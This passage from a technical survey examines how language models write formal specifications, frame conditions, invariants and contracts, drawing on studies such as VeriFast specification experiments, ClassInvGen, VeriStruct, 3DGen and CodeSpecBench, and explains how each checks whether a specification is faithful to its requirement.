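If the balances are 50, 20 and 70 and somebody deposits 10 into account 1, the new balances are 0, 30 and 70. The method has emptied account 0, but it still meets the contract, because the postcondition covers only account i. The contract needs another line:

```
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < balances.Length && j != i
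            ==> balances[j] == old(balances[j])
```

Frame conditions specify what may change. Leaving one out makes the postcondition too permissive, and back-translation would probably miss the fault. The requirement doesn't mention the other accounts, so a description that omits them seems to match it. A test that checks only account i would also miss the fault, but a person who saw all three balances before and after the deposit would easily notice it.

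In C, two pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) can refer to the same place, which causes a related problem. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a function that adds two numbers from a buffer and stores the sum at an address the caller supplies. The function copies the first number to that address, then adds the second. For 3 and 5, the result should be 8. But if the caller supplies the address of the 5, the first step overwrites it with 3, and the result is 6.

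An existing tool generated a contract for this function that allowed changes only at the supplied address, and a verifier fully proved it. The contract permitted the bad call because it didn't require the two memory regions to be separate. Its postcondition can't have required the right sum either, or the proof would have failed.

AutoFraming analyses the code to find pointers that might overlap and locations that might change, then has a model write the rest of the contract around the resulting frame conditions. Zhou and colleagues report error-free frame conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real C systems. However, because the tool works from code rather than a requirement, its conditions can reflect a fault in the code. Given a C version of the faulty deposit, it would presumably list account 0 among the locations that may change, which describes the code accurately but is not what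 the bank wanted.

Separation logic, a logic for programs that manage memory, builds these conditions into its notation. A precondition lists the non-overlapping pieces of memory that the function owns during the call. The function can't touch any other existing memory, so the specification doesn't need a clause stating that the rest stays unchanged.

A class invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every public method runs, so it belongs in both the precondition and the postcondition of each one. In a doubly linked list, for example, each element points to the next one and the previous one, so going forward one step and then back must lead to the same element. A method may break this condition while it rearranges the links, but must restore it before it finishes.

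### C functions that manage memory

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write separation logic specifications for VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages. They used 303 functions from 60 C programs, ten of which they wrote themselves so that no model could have seen them in training.

Each function came in three versions. One described the intended behaviour in English, another gave a formal contract, and the last added details that VeriFast needs, such as limits on the size of integers. The model had to supply everything else required for a proof. After pilot studies with ten models and eight kinds of prompt, Fan and colleagues ran the full set on three models, with one answer per function and no repairs. The table shows the percentage of functions that VeriFast verified:

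| What the model received | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 26.1 | 36.0 | 11.9 | 24.6 |
| Formal contract | 24.1 | 38.9 | 25.4 | 29.5 |
| Formal contract with details | 39.3 | 44.2 | 36.3 | 39.9 |

The overall rate was 31.4%. It was 51.2% for the simpler functions but only 11.4% for those with loops and 12.3% for multithreaded ones.

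Models still failed most of the time when given a detailed formal contract, so the proofs were a large part of the difficulty. The researchers repaired 354 failed answers by hand and classified 1,652 errors. About 23% were mistakes in notation or types. In another 71%, the model left out or misstated something VeriFast needed, usually a step showing that the function owned a piece of memory, but the specification wasn't logically wrong. Only 6% were logical errors, such as a loop invariant that was too weak. Repair loops might fix many of these errors, as they did in Faria and colleagues' Dafny experiments. In *Evaluating the Ability of GPT-4o to Generate Verifiable Specifications in VeriFast*, Fan, Ni and Rego (2024) had already found that GPT-4o's specifications preserved behaviour but often failed to verify.

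To check faithfulness, at least two of the researchers compared each contract with the version the model had received. Of the 909 contracts written from English, they judged 649 (71%) equivalent to that version, 103 stronger, 114 weaker and 43 different in other ways. They count the stronger ones as successes, although a stronger contract can be too restrictive. The reviewers initially disagreed about more than 275 of the contracts written from English, and they attribute this disagreement to ambiguity in the descriptions. Across all three kinds of input, their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

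The models also changed what the code does in 7% of the answers based on English descriptions. The verification rates count every answer that VeriFast accepted, so they may include some of these altered programs.

Some of the requirements were themselves weak. The function `append_tail`, for example, adds a value to the end of a list, but its English description and formal contract both require only that it receive a list without cycles and return one. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy both. A model could therefore get full marks for preserving the intended behaviour even if its contract doesn't require the function to add anything.

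### Invariants and contracts for data structures

In *ClassInvGen*, Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write invariants for C++ classes. The model received the code with its comments and variable names, but no separate requirement in English.

The model also writes tests, which are sequences of method calls without expected results. ClassInvGen checks each invariant at the start and end of every public method while the tests run. If an invariant fails, the model can try up to three times to repair it. On nine textbook data structures, 77% of the invariants passed a separate set of unit tests without this filtering, and all passed with it. The researchers reviewed the passing invariants by hand and judged them correct. They also created mutants, which are copies of the programs with small changes. The unit tests missed 1,057 of the mutants, and the invariants caught 118 of those.

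A comparison with Daikon shows why the manual review was necessary. Daikon inferred that the elements of a vector (a resizable array) are always in ascending order, because the tests happened to add them in that order. The separate unit tests also added them in ascending order, so they did not catch the false invariant.

Sun and colleagues then tried ClassInvGen on classes from the solver Z3, including one with 1,635 lines of code. One of Z3's main developers reviewed the 56 invariants it produced for that class and judged 11 distinct ones correct and useful. These included both invariants that the developers had written themselves, which the researchers had hidden from the model. Another five were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless (for example, that a true-or-false variable is either true or false), two were wrong, and the rest were repeats. This review is better evidence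 of faithfulness than a test score, because the reviewer knew what the code was meant to do.

But ClassInvGen discards any invariant that the code violates, so a bug in a class could eliminate the invariant that would expose it. The researchers had fixed a few bugs in the textbook classes beforehand. Invariants also don't describe what a method should achieve, so an `insert` method that does nothing preserves every invariant of a list.

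*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a tool built for Verus, also writes preconditions and postconditions. It works from Rust code and unit tests, without a written requirement. Along with these contracts, it writes invariants, proofs and a "view" of each data structure, a mathematical description that hides how the program stores the data.

For example, a ring buffer stores a queue in an array whose end connects back to its start. In an array with four positions, the oldest element might be at position 3 and the next at position 0. The view contains only these two elements, in order. The contract for adding an element can then require the new view to be the old view with that element at the end, wherever the elements are in the array.

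VeriStruct, using OpenAI's o1, verified 128 of 129 functions and completed 10 of 11 modules. Claude Code, a general coding agent, completed 8 modules using Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are counts of successful proofs.

The unit tests check faithfulness. As in Faria and colleagues' pipeline, the verifier must prove the test assertions using only the contracts. If it can't prove an assertion, VeriStruct instructs the model to strengthen the postcondition of the method called just before that assertion. This exposes an overly permissive contract only if a test covers the missing condition. In the bank example, a test would have to assert that account 0 still holds 50 after the deposit into account 1.

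### From protocol documents to parsers

Unlike ClassInvGen and VeriStruct, which start mainly from code, *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) starts mainly from text. It uses GPT-4 to translate RFCs, the public documents that define internet protocols, into a small language called 3D. A 3D specification describes the fields of a message and the values they may have. A compiler turns it into a C parser that provably accepts exactly the messages the specification allows. Nobody has to write or verify the parser separately, but a mistake in the specification produces a parser for the wrong format.

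Microsoft already uses handwritten 3D specifications in Windows 11. Writing about 5,000 lines of them took 18 months, according to an earlier report that Fakhoury and colleagues cite. 3DGen is meant to reduce this work.

3DGen starts with a draft specification and real messages collected from the internet. A solver generates more messages, some that the draft accepts and some that it rejects. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, labels each message valid or invalid, and the model revises the draft when its results differ from Wireshark's labels.

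The researchers tried 20 formats, with five attempts each. For nine, at least one specification agreed with every label. For the other 11, they concluded that Wireshark's labels didn't match the RFC, mostly because Wireshark was too lenient. The GRE protocol, for example, requires the version number to be zero, but Wireshark also accepts other values, probably because a variant of the protocol uses 1. Two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, after which every format had at least one specification that passed. (Lahiri later listed DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC among the 20 formats, but none of them is in the original list.)

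The 20 successes therefore depend partly on human judgement, and the researchers made their corrections while investigating why the generated specifications had failed. Some of these corrections were debatable. The RFC for another protocol, RTP, states that the version it defines is 2. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a strong constraint, but they relabelled messages with other versions as invalid, in line with the model's specification.

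They also used a solver to compare specifications that had passed the same tests. Of the eight formats with several passing specifications, seven had at least two that accepted different messages. One specification for the ARP protocol wrongly allowed extra data at the end of a message, and no test included such a message. When they compared 3DGen's output with handwritten specifications for seven of the formats, they found mistakes in three of the handwritten ones. In two other cases, a generated specification matched Wireshark but omitted a necessary restriction.

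Labeling messages "valid" or "invalid" can't reveal every misunderstanding. Many protocols store the more significant byte of a number first, so the bytes 5 and 180 mean 5 × 256 + 180 = 1,460. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that it is easy to specify the reverse order by mistake, which gives 180 × 256 + 5 = 46,085. If the field can have any value, both specifications accept the same messages, so neither the labels nor the solver's comparison would expose the mistake. A test would have to check the decoded number.

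### Requests to change existing code

Most software development consists of changing existing code. Lahiri gives the examples "fix this bug," "add caching," and "handle the empty-input edge case." He argues that the intent in such cases includes the existing code, tests and specifications as well as the words of the request.

For a simple function, this can be written as two conditions. Let p be the old program, p′ the new one, D the set of inputs whose results should change, and Q the new postcondition:

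x is in D ⇒ Q(x, p′(x))

x is not in D ⇒ p′(x) = p(x)

For the empty-input request, D contains only the empty input. For "fix this bug", someone has to decide which of the old results were wrong. For "add caching", D is empty, because the program should give the same answers faster.

For stored data, comparing single calls isn't enough. Suppose the bank adds a cache to the method that looks up balances. The program looks up account 1, finds 20 and saves that number in the cache. Somebody then deposits 10, and the next lookup returns the saved 20 instead of 30. Tests that always start with an empty cache and make one lookup would miss this. The contract needs an invariant that every saved balance equals the real one:

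```
forall i :: i in cache ==> cache[i] == balances[i]
```

`Deposit` must now update the cache or delete the old entry, although deposits were not part of the request. The old contract for lookups may also have forbidden them to change anything, which would rule out saving a balance. Someone has to decide whether users relied on that condition or whether it only described the old code.

In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model received the issue description, relevant code and the signatures of the functions the fix changed. It had to write executable preconditions and postconditions for these functions, including conditions on how stored data may change. These conditions had to accept what the repaired code did in every test and reject what the faulty code did in the tests that exposed the bug.

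The best of 15 models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 20.2% of the issues. Most errors came from failing to resolve dependencies on other code in the repository, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the models misunderstood the requests. For each issue, about 120 regression tests check that a contract doesn't reject behaviour that should continue, but only about three check that it rejects wrong behaviour, and those cover only the original bug. A contract can still pass if it catches this bug but allows the new code to break something else. Deliberately adding other bugs to the repaired code would test whether the contract catches them.

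*LM2Alloy* (2026) describes a way to look for differences between documentation and code in production repositories. In separate chats, GPT-4o writes one specification from a project's README file and another from its source code, both in the modelling language Alloy. The paper treats structural differences between the two specifications as a sign that the code no longer matches its requirements. But a difference can also come from an incomplete README, a mistake in either translation, or a requested change that nobody has added to the documentation.
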